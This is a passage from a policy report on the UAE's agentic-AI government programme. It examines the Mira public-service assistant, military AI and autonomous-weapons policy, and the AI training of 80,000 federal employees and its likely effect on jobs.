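| Identity check | Login with UAE Pass | Mira "knows" the user | Not the method, though UAE Pass is likely |
| Data from other bodies | The accountant collects it | Mira draws on what government bodies hold | Explained in general, without naming the bodies |
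| Documents | The accountant uploads them | Mira prepares and presents them | Explained |
| Medical test | The spouse visits a health centre | Presumably the same | Unknown |
| Confirmation | The accountant submits the form | Mira helps to review the data and confirm the request | Partly explained |
| Payment | The accountant pays online | Presumably within the conversation | Unknown |
| Decision | The ICP grants or refuses the renewal | Unknown | Unknown |

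The steps that officials have explained are mostly ones the applicant does now. Having Mira do them would still save a good deal of work. The accountant wouldn't need to know which office handles the renewal or what it requires. According to the news site 24.ae, Mira would act on the family's behalf, using data and official documents that government bodies already have.

Collecting this data may be harder than holding the conversation. The ICP has the family's identity records, but the lease is likely to be with Sharjah's municipality and the insurance policy with a private company. Mira would need a connection to all three. If one were missing, it would have to ask the accountant to upload a document, which would make the renewal more like the current process.

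The confirmation step also needs a clearer rule. Al Bayan reports that Mira will help with reviewing data, confirming requests and completing transactions, "according to the requirements of each service". This could mean that nothing goes to the ICP until the accountant has seen and approved it, or that only some services require approval. Al Gergawi spoke of a government that anticipates people's needs, so Mira may eventually start some renewals itself, as AutoGov does in Abu Dhabi.

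### Who grants or refuses the visa

Sheikh Mohammed said that a user would ask for a service and Mira would "execute" it. The accountant executes a renewal by submitting a complete application, while the ICP executes it by issuing the visa. The launch accounts don't make clear which he meant, and this difference is larger than any other in the table.

In the least automated arrangement, Mira would submit the application and an officer would decide, perhaps with a recommendation from other software, which would be the second or third degree of delegation. The ICP could instead let software approve renewals that meet every requirement and send the rest to an officer. Those automatic approvals would be at the fourth degree, but only an officer could refuse an application. In the most automated arrangement, the software would also refuse applications.

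Al Bayan interviewed two academics about the launch. Saleh Al Hamouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, said Mira would take over routine tasks and leave employees with complex decisions, exceptional cases and oversight. Al Sayed Bakhit of Zayed University also expected employees to handle cases that need professional judgement. Their comments fit the middle arrangement but don't bind the ICP.

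The middle arrangement would be best for residency. If software wrongly approves a renewal, the ICP can usually correct the mistake later, but a wrong refusal may force a family to leave before anyone corrects it.

Even if only officers could refuse applications, Mira could still turn people away before they apply. Suppose it compares the accountant's basic salary with the minimum for sponsoring a family and replies that the spouse isn't eligible. An officer might have counted employer-provided housing and approved the renewal. But without an application, there would be no official refusal and probably nothing to appeal against, and the mistake wouldn't appear in the ICP's statistics. Mira should therefore let users apply even when it predicts a refusal, and record the cases in which it advised against applying.

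### Business licences and traffic fines

The five areas due in March don't include business licences or traffic fines. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first AI government service bundles* reports that a package of AI services approved in May was partly for businesses and investors, so some business services could still come early. But the larger obstacle for both licences and fines is that the individual emirates are responsible for much of the work.

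Someone who wants to open a driving school in Ajman needs approval from the federal Ministry of Interior and a licence from the emirate. The Cabinet's order covers the ministry, so Mira should be able to request the approval by the end of 2027, and register the school for tax if necessary. It could check the owner's identity and fill in the forms with data the government already has. The ministry would still have to judge whether the school meets its requirements. As with visas, it is unclear whether an officer or software would do this.

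The order doesn't require Ajman to let Mira issue or renew the licence. Ajman has its own AI service for trade licences, so the owner might start with Mira and finish with Ajman's service. If the two can't exchange information, the owner would again have to carry documents from one office to the next, which Mira is meant to prevent.

A traffic fine can also involve both levels of government. If a speed camera in Dubai catches a driver from Ajman, Dubai's police issue the fine, but the driver can pay it through the federal Ministry of Interior's app. Once the ministry's services are on Mira, the driver could presumably ask about the fine and pay it in the same conversation. Dubai would still decide whether to reduce or cancel it. Parking and toll fines come from other emirate bodies, and Mira might not show them.

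| Matter | Who decides | Place in the announced plan |
|---|---|---|
| Residence visa in six emirates | The ICP | First group, from March 2027 |
| Residence visa in Dubai | Dubai's directorate, under federal law | Unclear |
| Emirates ID and passport | The ICP | First group, from March 2027 |
| Federal approval for some trades | A federal ministry | By the end of 2027 |
| Business licence | The emirate's economic department | Outside the Cabinet's order |
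| Traffic fine | Usually the emirate's police | Federal payment service by the end of 2027, the rest outside the order |

It is unclear whether Mira will cover Dubai's visas, which affects a very large number of people. Dubai's residency directorate isn't part of the ICP and already has Salama for renewals. Officials promised Mira to citizens and residents across the country, which suggests they intend to include Dubai's visas, but the order to "federal entities" doesn't make that certain.

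Sheikh Mohammed also called Mira "one interface for all government services", without the word "federal", so it may come to include the emirates' services too. The national portal is a precedent, because it already provides information and services from both levels of government, according to U.ae's *About this platform*. Al Hamouri expects Mira to make it easier to link them. The emirates could connect their services voluntarily, though the two largest have their own assistants to promote. Abu Dhabi has TAMM, and Dubai has the DubaiNow app, which offers 380 services, according to a caption in Bin Bishr's *Mira is a milestone* (2026). Dubai is also developing AI agents that let people request and complete services in conversation, according to Arab Digital Economy's *Dubai directs to integrate all services into a unified digital platform*, so its residents may well end up with two government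 assistants.

### Records that government collects once

Mira depends on two data policies the Cabinet approved in April, one on official digital records and one on sharing data the government has already collected. The records policy also provides for a guide to the government's records and continuous checks on their quality, according to Dubai Media Office.

In the accountant's case, the first policy determines which record of the lease counts, so Mira has a way to choose if it finds different dates in different databases. The second lets the ICP get that record from the municipality. Without it, Mira might locate the right record but have no permission to use it.

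The policies should reduce mistakes from repeated typing, but a mistake in the official record can spread further than one on a form. Suppose a clerk entered the spouse's date of birth incorrectly when the family arrived. At present, the spouse might write the correct date on the next form, and an officer would notice the difference. If Mira copies the official record into every application, every form will have the same wrong date. The spouse may find out only when the date doesn't match a new passport.

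Making digital records official also gives an applicant's paper documents less weight. The accountant might have a signed new lease while the municipality's database still shows the old, expired one. Under the policy, the database would normally prevail. A quick way to correct the database is therefore as important as the connection to it, and the correction has to reach every office that has already copied the mistake. Dubai Media Office's account promises continuous data quality but doesn't explain how a resident could challenge a record.

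### Privacy

A single assistant for school reports, medical appointments, pensions and visas could link records about a person that separate offices now handle. The records can stay where they are, and Mira can look up each one when needed. But an official or intruder with broad access to Mira might then be able to see records that previously took several passwords and requests to reach.

Another worry is that an office could use data for a purpose the person never expected. The medical test for residence looks for particular diseases, but a patient's full file may include depression, a pregnancy or a long list of prescriptions. If the same assistant handles both medical appointments and visas, a strict barrier has to keep that file's contents from the officer considering a visa renewal.

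The conversations could be just as revealing. A worker might ask Mira how long a dismissed employee can stay in the country, which suggests that the worker has lost a job or is about to. If immigration officials could read the question, cautious people would stop asking and miss deadlines that Mira could have told them about. The launch accounts don't explain how long the government will keep conversations or who may read them.

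The data-sharing policy sets governance rules and protects privacy and information security, according to Dubai Media Office. FedAI's security, the new zero trust policy and the limits in the August design guide will presumably apply to Mira as well.

These measures mainly protect data from outsiders and from software that exceeds its permissions. They do less to limit a ministry that gives itself broad permissions. The country's 2021 general data protection law doesn't fill this gap, because it exempts government data and the government bodies that control or process personal data. Separate legislation covers health data. The limits on Mira will therefore depend heavily on the governance rules in the April policy, which the official account mentions but doesn't set out.

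Other governments that ask people for their data only once have given them more visible control over it. A 2018 European Union regulation generally requires public offices to have a person's explicit request before exchanging their documents across borders, and to let the person preview a document before an office uses it. Estonia lets people see which public bodies have looked up their records in several national databases. Mira could offer both in the same conversation by showing the accountant the lease before sending it and keeping a list of every office that looked at the family's file.

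It could also share less data. To renew the visa, the ICP needs to know whether the spouse has valid insurance, but not which treatments the insurer has paid for, so the insurer could answer yes or no. Sharing less matters particularly because the April policy includes private companies, and a connection that lets Mira get data from an insurer could also send government data to the insurer.

In a comment article for The National a week after the launch, Bin Bishr argued that people must control their AI agents. This is harder with Mira than with an assistant that a person chooses and pays for. Al Gergawi called Mira the government's personal assistant, and the government also decides on the visa. An independent adviser could tell the accountant that a different visa would suit the family better, or that a refusal looks wrong. Mira could do this too, but only if the government designs it to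 help people argue with the government. An employee at a service counter has the same divided role, though, and both the applicant and the office benefit when an application is complete.

### What "exclusive" could mean

The Cabinet approved Mira as the "unified and exclusive platform" for the UAE government's services, according to Arabic headlines in Aletihad and at Sky News Arabia. The shared wording suggests that both outlets took the phrase from an official text. The English version of the Cabinet's decisions in Gulf News omits the word "exclusive". It includes an instruction for federal entities to connect to Mira, but none to close anything.

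The headlines could mean that ministries will eventually shut their own apps and websites and provide all their digital services through Mira. They could also mean that Mira will replace service counters and telephone lines as well. The first reading is more likely, because Al Bayan presents Mira as a way to avoid moving between platforms, and Bakhit expected it to reduce the pressure on service centres, which implies that the centres will stay open.

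Calling a platform "unified" has not so far meant that it is the only one. A guide to the national portal already calls U.ae the "unified digital platform" for government information and services, but Al Hammadi's *UAE launches unified platform with 121 digital services under zero bureaucracy drive* describes a separate portal run by the Ministry of Energy and Infrastructure. An "exclusive" platform would be a real change, because the ministry would presumably have to give up its own.

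Closing some of the old routes would save money and reduce the risk that two systems give the same person different answers. But if Mira fails when it is the only digital route, nobody can renew anything online. It would be prudent to keep the ministries' existing forms until Mira has run reliably for about a year, which for most of them would mean well beyond the end of 2027.

Some residents have no smartphone, some can't see or speak well enough to use the app, and others don't trust software with a decision this important. They need an alternative to Mira even when it works. The launch accounts don't mention a plan to close the counters or a guarantee to keep them. In its summary of the August guide, the government promises help from a person when needed, but it doesn't specify whether residents can choose a person from the start.

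A counter can also stay open without being a real alternative. If an application through Mira takes ten minutes and one at the counter takes three weeks, people will use Mira whether they trust it or not. An employee could sit with the applicant and use Mira on their behalf, so that both routes take the same time and cost the same. That would help people who struggle with the technology but not those who object to it, for whom the ICP would need to accept an ordinary form and have an officer read it.

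### Foreign residents

Foreigners make up roughly nine-tenths of the population, and they have more at stake than citizens. A citizen may miss a flight if Mira delays a passport, but if it delays a residence visa past the expiry date and any grace period, the resident can be fined 50 dirhams a day and may lose the right to work. One decision can also affect a whole household, because a spouse's visa normally can't continue for long after the visa of the resident sponsoring them ends.

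This weakens consent. A citizen who dislikes how Mira uses medical data can refuse and put up with some inconvenience, but a foreign resident may fear that refusing will mean losing the visa, even if officials never intended it to count against them. For residency, firm limits on what the ICP can see would therefore protect people better than asking for consent.

Many foreign workers may also get less from Mira than was promised at its launch. Their employers sponsor their visas and handle the renewals, often through an employee or an outside office that specialises in government paperwork. If the ICP treats the employer as the user, workers might be unable to start a renewal through Mira, even though their own right to stay is at risk.

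Mira could still help such a worker considerably without deciding anything. It could tell them, in their own language, when their visa expires, whether their employer has applied to renew it, and what the application contains. At present, a worker whose employer forgets the renewal or lies about it may find out late. Providing this information would be only the first degree of delegation, and the ICP already has most of it.

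Bakhit proposed judging Mira by the time it saves, the steps it removes and the share of transactions that succeed on the first attempt. The ICP could publish the first-attempt success rate separately for each language and for people who apply with help. If Arabic and English speakers nearly always succeed the first time but Bengali speakers often don't, the overall rate could still be high even though the people with the most to lose get the worst service.

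## AI in the UAE Ministry of Defence

The federal government is also bringing AI into its armed forces, but it discloses much less about this work than about Mira, which will serve the public. In April 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced that it was preparing a package of digital transformation and AI projects, Gulf News reported. The article includes no budget, timetable or list of projects.

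The Office of the Assistant Minister of State for Digital Transformation, Technology and Artificial Intelligence oversees the package with "strategic partners" not named in the account. The ministry wants AI to support planning and data analysis. It also wants better systems for managing its resources and hopes to respond faster to security threats at home and abroad. Its broadest aim is to integrate AI "across defence operations", which could include anything from payroll to air defence.

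Major General Mubarak Saeed Al Jabri probably runs the office, since the military magazine Al Jundi gives the general almost the same title. Al Jabri opened an earlier conference with a speech on the spread of intelligent unmanned technologies in defence, transport, energy and healthcare. A speech by the officer who probably runs the ministry's digital projects doesn't make unmanned systems part of the April package.

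On 9 June 2026 Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the defence minister, chaired a Defence Council meeting that reviewed programmes to improve efficiency and readiness, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed chairs second Defence Council Meeting of 2026* (2026). In a post on X, which Emarat Al Youm published, Sheikh Hamdan promised to speed up the adoption of "innovative solutions". These could include AI, but he didn't mention it in the post.

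### Whether the ministry counts towards the 50 per cent target

The framework that the Cabinet approved in May gives "each ministry and federal entity" a role in the Agentic AI Project, according to Dubai Media Office. Read literally, that includes the Ministry of Defence, though the official wording does not state this explicitly. Sheikh Hamdan also attended the April Cabinet meeting that launched the project.

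The ministry linked its own package to a different plan, the UAE Digital Transformation Strategy 2031. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Defense Capabilities Through AI Innovation* discusses both the package and the 50 per cent target but does not count the package towards the target. The target probably includes the ministry, at least for its administrative work, but a government could reasonably exempt its armed forces from a target for public services and office procedures.

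Whether the Ministry of Defence counts towards the target could change the final percentage. Suppose the federal government has 600 operations, 120 of them in Defence, and the other bodies convert 240 of their 480. Without Defence, the share is 50 per cent. If Defence counts but has converted nothing, the share is 40 per cent. If Defence reports 100 conversions and keeps the list secret, the share is 57 per cent and nobody outside the government can check it. Publishing the result both with and without Defence would solve most of this problem.

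If the plan included the Ministry of Defence, the Prime Minister would also assess the defence minister on speed of AI adoption, and that would be a bad reason to shorten the testing of software that soldiers rely on in combat.

### The defence minister and the AI companies

Sheikh Hamdan also attended the announcement of the FedAI partners on 27 November. Emirates 24|7's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses launch of UAE Government AI partnership network* (2026) describes him as a witness, while the headline of The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) gives him a more active role. He is also Crown Prince of Dubai and a Deputy Prime Minister, so he had reasons to attend that were unrelated to the armed forces.

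His presence is therefore weak evidence that the military will use FedAI. The ministry could use the platform to buy office equipment and still keep operational data on separate networks, as armed forces usually do with classified material.

In October Sheikh Hamdan, the defence minister, learned about the products of TACTICA AI at a meeting of the Advanced Technology Research Council in Abu Dhabi. Sky News Arabia reported that the company uses agentic AI to support decisions and improve readiness in "vital sectors". The briefing doesn't mean that the defence ministry has bought the products, and "vital sectors" could include electricity or health.

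Another Emirati company, defenseAI, develops military command-and-control software, which commanders use to follow a battle and direct their forces. Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. defenseAI تطلق أعمالها رسمياً في الدولة* (2026) reports that the company announced its launch on 28 November, the day after the FedAI event. El Mawkef Al Arabi's *defenseAI الإماراتية تشغّل أنظمتها الدفاعية الأولى* (2026) reports that the company has more than 100 engineers and says its first systems are running, but that it is still discussing requirements and integration with defence bodies. Those talks may or may not lead to a contract with the UAE's own ministry.

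The software is supposed to speed up decisions while keeping humans "firmly accountable", according to Technical Review Middle East's *UAE sovereign military AI expands as defenseAI launches C5I suite*. Accountability is weaker than control. At the fourth degree of delegation, if software chose a target and fired by itself, the army could still hold the commander who switched it on accountable afterwards. At the third degree, the commander could stop a mistake before anyone was hurt.

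### The task force with the United States

The clearest plan for military AI in the UAE is a joint unit with the United States named Task Force Talon Synapse. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced it on 28 July. About 20 American and Emirati specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity will work in Abu Dhabi, according to CENTCOM (2026). They will use AI to support intelligence work, protect critical infrastructure and monitor regional security.

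The release announced "an agreement", but the two governments had not yet signed the memorandum of understanding that was the first step. A Central Command spokesman said they hoped to sign it within weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* (2026). Ata reported in *Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit* that the formal launch was still "weeks" away on 22 August.

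The extent of the Ministry of Defence's involvement in the project is also unclear. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, discussed the idea with the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper. Central Command also met Emirati defence officials in June, but its release doesn't specify which Emirati body will supply staff or give them orders.

The war with Iran explains some of the urgency. DefenseScoop reports that the UAE has intercepted thousands of Iranian projectiles, taken part in joint strikes on Iran's weapons and supplied intelligence to its partners. Iran has in turn attacked infrastructure in the UAE, including American data processing facilities. A unit that uses AI to spot threats to power stations and data centres would therefore have many threats to monitor.

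A former senior American defence official, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop, supported such partnerships in principle but called this announcement "unusually broad". The official wondered whether it was mainly a signal, and what the UAE would receive in return for its data and intelligence. The official also wanted to know what classified information the two sides could share, who would approve this and how they would protect their networks from Iranian hackers. A team of 20 could develop useful tools for analysts but could do little without access to good data, so these questions may matter more than the choice of AI model.

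### Which uses the announcements cover

Military AI covers tasks with very different risks. An agent that drafts a contract for boots does much the same work as one in any other ministry, and staff can correct its mistakes. In maintenance, software might use vibration readings to predict when a helicopter's gearbox will fail. A false alarm wastes a part, while a missed fault could kill the crew. In intelligence, software might mistake a truck in a drone image for a missile launcher, and a strike on the truck could kill civilians.

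| Use | The ministry's April package | The task force with the US |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, such as personnel, purchasing and documents | Probably, under planning, data analysis and resource management | Not mentioned |
| Logistics and maintenance | Possibly, under resource management | Not mentioned |
| Intelligence | Possibly, under data analysis | Yes, including regional monitoring |
| Targeting and weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

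The April package is most consistent with office work, although the ministry didn't name specific office uses, such as personnel files or purchasing. The phrase "across defence operations" doesn't limit where the AI could be used, but it is too vague to count as an announcement of AI weapons.

The task force is closer to combat. Central Command told DefenseScoop that it would equip troops with AI tools for real operations. Intelligence can also feed directly into targeting, since finding a missile launcher is much of the work of attacking it. But the same information could be used to warn a city or move a ship, and the announcement doesn't list choosing targets or controlling weapons among the unit's tasks.

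### The UAE's position on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without human input. Some air defence systems can already work this way against incoming missiles, because their crews may have only seconds to react.

The UAE's votes at the United Nations have moved towards supporting international talks on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on them, which asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views. The UAE was one of 11 countries that abstained, along with China, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Four countries voted against it.

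A year later the UAE voted for a second resolution, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The resolution created a new forum for discussing the weapons and what to do about them. It passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch.

The change is real but modest, because the UAE voted to create a forum, not to ban the weapons. The United States also supported the 2024 resolution, but two years later it was among the arms producers, along with Russia, whose opposition weakened the agreement at UN talks on these weapons in Geneva, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement left open whether any future rules would be legally binding. The talks ended in November with a plan for more talks but no firm commitment, according to the headline of Newsday's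 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UAE's votes in 2023 and 2024 don't show whether it would accept binding rules.

In October 2026, 163 states supported another General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total doesn't show whether the UAE was one of them, though with so many in favour it may well have been.

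That same month Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, warned about the dangers of autonomous arms. He said the major powers must agree on how to regulate AI in destructive systems, according to Christou (2026), in *'Minimise catastrophes'*. This puts the main responsibility on larger countries, which is understandable. The UAE can't stop an arms race by itself, and a country under missile attack will hesitate to give up a defence that its enemy keeps. But his appeal doesn't limit the UAE's own forces, which he doesn't command.

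### Human control of military AI

The account of the April package and the task force announcement describe only broad aims. Neither includes a rule on which military decisions a person must make, or any information on who approves an attack. The ministry may have such a rule in its internal orders, since armed forces often keep secret the details of when they may open fire.

A government can publish a general rule without helping an enemy much. Since 2012, a public US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation, but outsiders can at least ask whether a particular weapon meets the standard.

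The UAE would need a rule that distinguishes between kinds of attack. People could die if an officer had to approve every shot at an incoming missile and took ten seconds too long. But software allowed to fire at anything that looks like a missile could shoot down an airliner, a serious danger in a country with some of the world's busiest air routes. The rule could, for example, allow automatic fire only at fast incoming missiles in airspace closed to civilian flights, and require a person's approval for any strike on people or vehicles. The ministry could publish such a rule without revealing how its radars work or where its launchers are.

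## Training 80,000 federal employees and what happens to their jobs

For most federal employees outside the armed forces, the project will start with a training course. On 18 May 2026 the Cabinet approved a programme to teach agentic AI to 80,000 of them. Sheikh Mohammed called it the largest training programme in the government's history and said it would include everyone from ministers to new recruits, according to Dubai Media Office.

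The programme divides employees into five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce, and employees who will train their colleagues. An online platform built with agentic AI is supposed to give each employee a course tailored to their job and current skills. For example, a procurement officer might learn to check an agent's comparison of bids, while a programmer might learn to limit which databases the agent can open. In late November, Ata still listed developing the platform as one of the programme's tasks.

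### What the courses teach

One of the partners is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. According to Zawya's *UAE Government announces strategic knowledge partnership with Mohamed bin Zayed University*, its courses cover how to introduce agents responsibly, manage them and use them in practice, with separate tracks for senior leaders. In the article, the aim is to turn all 80,000 employees into "Agentic AI experts". The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR), which runs the training, describes the aim more modestly, as teaching employees to use the technology effectively.

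The course for trainers has the most published detail. It will prepare 1,000 Emirati employees from 50 federal entities, in four groups of 250, according to FAHR's *Launch of the First Cohort of the Train-the-Trainer Programme for Agentic AI* (2026). Each group gets 60 hours of training over three months, or about five hours a week. The participants learn to design, build and govern agents, practise teaching, and carry out projects in their own offices.

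Sixty hours of training should be enough for a capable employee to build a simple agent and explain it to colleagues, but probably not to learn how to diagnose why an agent wrongly rejects one tax refund in two hundred. The course for ordinary employees is likely to be shorter, though the official accounts don't give its length.

On 27 November the government added nine technology companies as training partners. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, the consultancy Accenture and four Emirati companies: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight and AI71. They will help develop courses, laboratories and workshops.

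At least seven of the nine, or their parent companies, are also FedAI partners. These companies know their own products well, so they can teach employees things a university lecturer couldn't. But a supplier has little reason to teach a ministry when to avoid using an agent, or how to move to a competitor's model. The university would be a better choice to teach those lessons.

### How many employees have finished

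The first 250 trainers began on 3 September 2026, so they should be finishing about now. If the other groups follow one after another, the last will finish around September 2027, about seven months before the deadline for the 50 per cent target. Each trainer would then teach about 80 colleagues. That is manageable, but many employees would be trained after their ministry had introduced its agents, unless they learned through the platform or from the companies first.

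The accounts of the September and November launches do not include the number of employees who have completed the programme. An earlier course gives some idea of the possible pace. In 2025 the government made an online introduction to AI mandatory for more than 54,000 federal employees. Two months after that course launched, 50.5 per cent of those enrolled had finished it, according to *How the UAE government made AI training mandatory for more than 54,000*, an article on the website of the course provider, Apolitical.

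The government can get a basic course to many people quickly, but completion is a poor measure of skill because an employee can click through an online course without learning much. A more useful test would be to give employees an agent's work with deliberate mistakes in it and publish the share they find.

### Who works for the federal government

The 80,000 employees are probably roughly the whole federal civilian workforce, but the available counts don't match. The government's learning platform, Jahiz, serves more than 54,000 employees, according to FAHR (2026). Hit 96.7's undated report *FAHR* lists 57,109 Emirati employees in federal entities. Emiratis made up 65 per cent of the workforce in 2025, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Federal National Council Reviews Draft Law Approving the UAE Consolidated Final Accounts* (2026). If those two figures covered the same bodies in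 the same year, the total workforce would be about 88,000. The counts probably include different bodies, and the calculations below use 80,000.

Many of these people don't work at desks. In 2014 three-quarters of the 53,961 employees in FAHR's *Overview and Analysis of Employee Turnover in the UAE Federal Entities* were teachers, medical staff, mosque employees or holders of "military jobs", presumably mostly at the Ministry of Interior. The mix may have changed since. An agent can write up a patient's notes but can't take a blood sample, so the government could convert half of its services while agents took over much less than half of its employees' work.

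Government jobs have long been a main source of work for Emiratis and a way for the state to share its oil wealth with them. Many of these jobs were administrative. In an older article in The National, *Emiratis need to fill specialist roles*, the chairman of a Federal National Council committee said a ministry's offices had 850 to 900 employees, all Emirati administrators or managers. He said the country needed citizens to work as doctors and technicians. The breakdown from Hit 96.7 is more encouraging, with 34,714 Emiratis in specialist and professional jobs. Another 16,539 had "executive" roles, which probably means administrative staff, since the report counts managers separately.

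Foreigners hold the remaining 35 per cent of the 80,000 jobs, or about 28,000. Most of them would have to find another visa sponsor or leave the country if they lost their jobs.

### Whether costs can fall without job cuts

In April, the government listed lower costs among the project's aims. The Cabinet's decisions in May added efficiency and productivity, but included neither a target for cutting staff nor a guarantee that employees will keep their jobs. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the university's board, said the success of an AI-powered government depends on human competence and sound judgement, Zawya reported. This is a good reason to keep skilled people, but not a promise to keep all 80,000 employees.

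Pay and benefits cost the federal government 29 billion dirhams in 2025, or 42 per cent of its spending. Agents will reduce that bill only if the government employs fewer people or pays them less. If an officer who used to process 20 applications a day can now process 25, the cost per application falls by a fifth and people wait less, but the officer's salary stays the same.

The federal government could shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing employees who leave. In 2014, 2,187 employees left, or 4 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent the year before, according to FAHR's *Analysis of job turnover in the ministries and federal authorities* (2014). These figures are more than a decade old, so they support only a rough calculation. At 4 per cent a year, about 6,300 of 80,000 employees would leave within two years.

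The table compares such departures with the work that agents might save. It assumes that the government introduces agents into operations that take up half of employees' time, and replaces nobody who leaves. The lower two rows cover only office employees, who are assumed to still make up a quarter of the workforce. Their turnover is about 6 per cent, the rate in 2014 for employees outside teaching, medical, mosque and military jobs.

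| Employees affected | Time saved in the converted operations | Equivalent in full-time jobs | Departures in two years | Surplus jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80,000 | A fifth | 8,000 | 6,300 | 1,700 |
| All 80,000 | Half | 20,000 | 6,300 | 13,700 |
| 20,000 in offices | A fifth | 2,000 | 2,300 | None |
| 20,000 in offices | Half | 5,000 | 2,300 | 2,700 |

The government can therefore cut costs without dismissing anyone if agents save a modest amount of time, mostly in offices. But these goals conflict if it meets its own target of halving the time that operations take, assuming that "time" means employees' work. In the second row, the government would have to go about seven years without replacing employees who leave to absorb the surplus.

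The government could also keep the surplus employees and give them other work. The 2026 budget includes 7,842 vacant federal posts, according to Ata's *UAE federal vacancies set to rise to 7,842 in 2026*. But the government pays no salary for an empty post, so moving someone into one saves money only if it would otherwise have hired a new person. The employees' skills may not match the work either. The country is short of specialists in education, health and engineering, according to Gulf Today's *Only 56% Emiratisation could be realised last year, says federal report* (2025). A short course on AI agents would do little to prepare a licensing clerk to become a nurse, which would take years of study.

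Early retirement is another option, and the government ran such a programme across federal entities until 2022. The report described in Gulf Today found no clear arrangements for passing on the retirees' expertise. That loss would be more serious once agents are in use, because experienced employees are the most likely to notice when software misapplies a rule.

If the 29 billion dirhams covers the same 80,000 people, each costs about 360,000 dirhams a year, and cutting 6,300 jobs would save about 2.3 billion dirhams, or 3 per cent of federal spending. The government would also have to pay for the agents. It spent about 2 billion dirhams on digital transformation in 2025.

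### What ADNOC's figures measure

The effect on jobs depends mainly on how much time agents save. ADNOC, the model presented to ministers at the May retreat, has 115 agents and 3,000 employee-built models. It has trained 20,000 employees to build such models for their own jobs, and "utilisation" reached 80 per cent over 90 days, according to Dubai Media Office. These figures don't show how much time the agents save.

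ADNOC has about one active model for every seven trained employees. This suggests that people used what they learned, although several employees may share a model and a few enthusiasts may have built many.

The 80 per cent is harder to interpret because the account doesn't define utilisation. It could be the share of trained employees who used a model at least once in the 90 days, or the share of models that had any users. Under either definition, someone who had an agent summarise a single report could count as much as someone who used one all day.

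All four figures describe how widely ADNOC has adopted the technology. None covers hours saved, mistakes, cost or changes in the number of employees. The figures would be the same whether the technology had halved the finance department's work or only given it a better search tool.

Copying ADNOC would also create work for ministries. At ADNOC's rate, 80,000 trained federal employees would build 12,000 models. Each ministry would need to know which of its models handle personal data and who will maintain a model after the employee who built it changes jobs.

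### Evidence from other offices

Britain has published better figures on time saved. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents and summarises meetings. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That is 5.4 per cent of an eight-hour day. The same saving for all 80,000 federal employees in the UAE would equal the work of about 4,300 employees, fewer than normally leave in two years.

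Even this figure may be too high, because people are poor judges of how much time they save. The UK Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial in 2025 and found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. Employees might have spent the time they saved on better work or on more emails.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on workers' earnings or hours in 11 Danish occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other workers, while employment of older workers had held up. The two findings are compatible, since an employer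 can stop recruiting without changing the hours or pay of its existing staff.

These studies mostly cover chat assistants, which help with part of a task. An agent that completes a whole procedure could save much more, so the British and Danish results are better treated as a minimum for agents than as a forecast.

Experts who spoke to The National about the UAE's plans disagreed on how agents will affect jobs. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects that within a year or two agents will be able to do any task a person does at a computer. A series of agents might write a policy brief for a minister in 20 minutes instead of a day, he said. That would affect well-paid advisers as well as clerks. Nikhil D'Souza, of the Dubai human resources company Nathan & Nathan, expects employers to redesign jobs more than eliminate them, with employees supervising and checking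 AI systems.

Daley's claim is about tasks and D'Souza's is about jobs, so both could be right. A labour inspector still has to visit the building site even if an agent writes the reports. But there could still be fewer of D'Souza's redesigned jobs. If preparing a file by hand takes an hour and checking one prepared by an agent takes ten minutes, one employee can do the work of six. The other five keep their jobs only if applications increase, the office spends more time on each case, or their employer gives them other work.

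The article also mentions job cuts that companies have linked to AI, including 14,000 corporate roles at Amazon and 7,000 at Standard Chartered. These cuts are weak evidence of what the technology can do, because a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. They are also a poor guide to what the UAE government will do, because, unlike a company, it has political reasons to employ citizens.

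### Who would lose work first

Foreign employees are the easiest to let go, because the government can decline to renew their contracts. In 2014, 119 federal employees left because their contracts ended early or weren't renewed, another 75 because citizens replaced them, and only two because of restructuring. Non-renewals made up at least 16 per cent of departures in 2013 but only about 5 per cent in 2014, even with early terminations included, so the government can evidently use them much more in some years than in others.

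There is political pressure in the same direction. Of the 3,971 people whom federal entities hired in 2024, 44 per cent were foreigners. Members of the Federal National Council objected that any job a citizen can do should go to a citizen, Gulf Today reported. Cutting 6,300 jobs held by foreigners would raise the Emirati share of the workforce from 65 to nearly 71 per cent without any new Emirati hires, which officials could present as progress.

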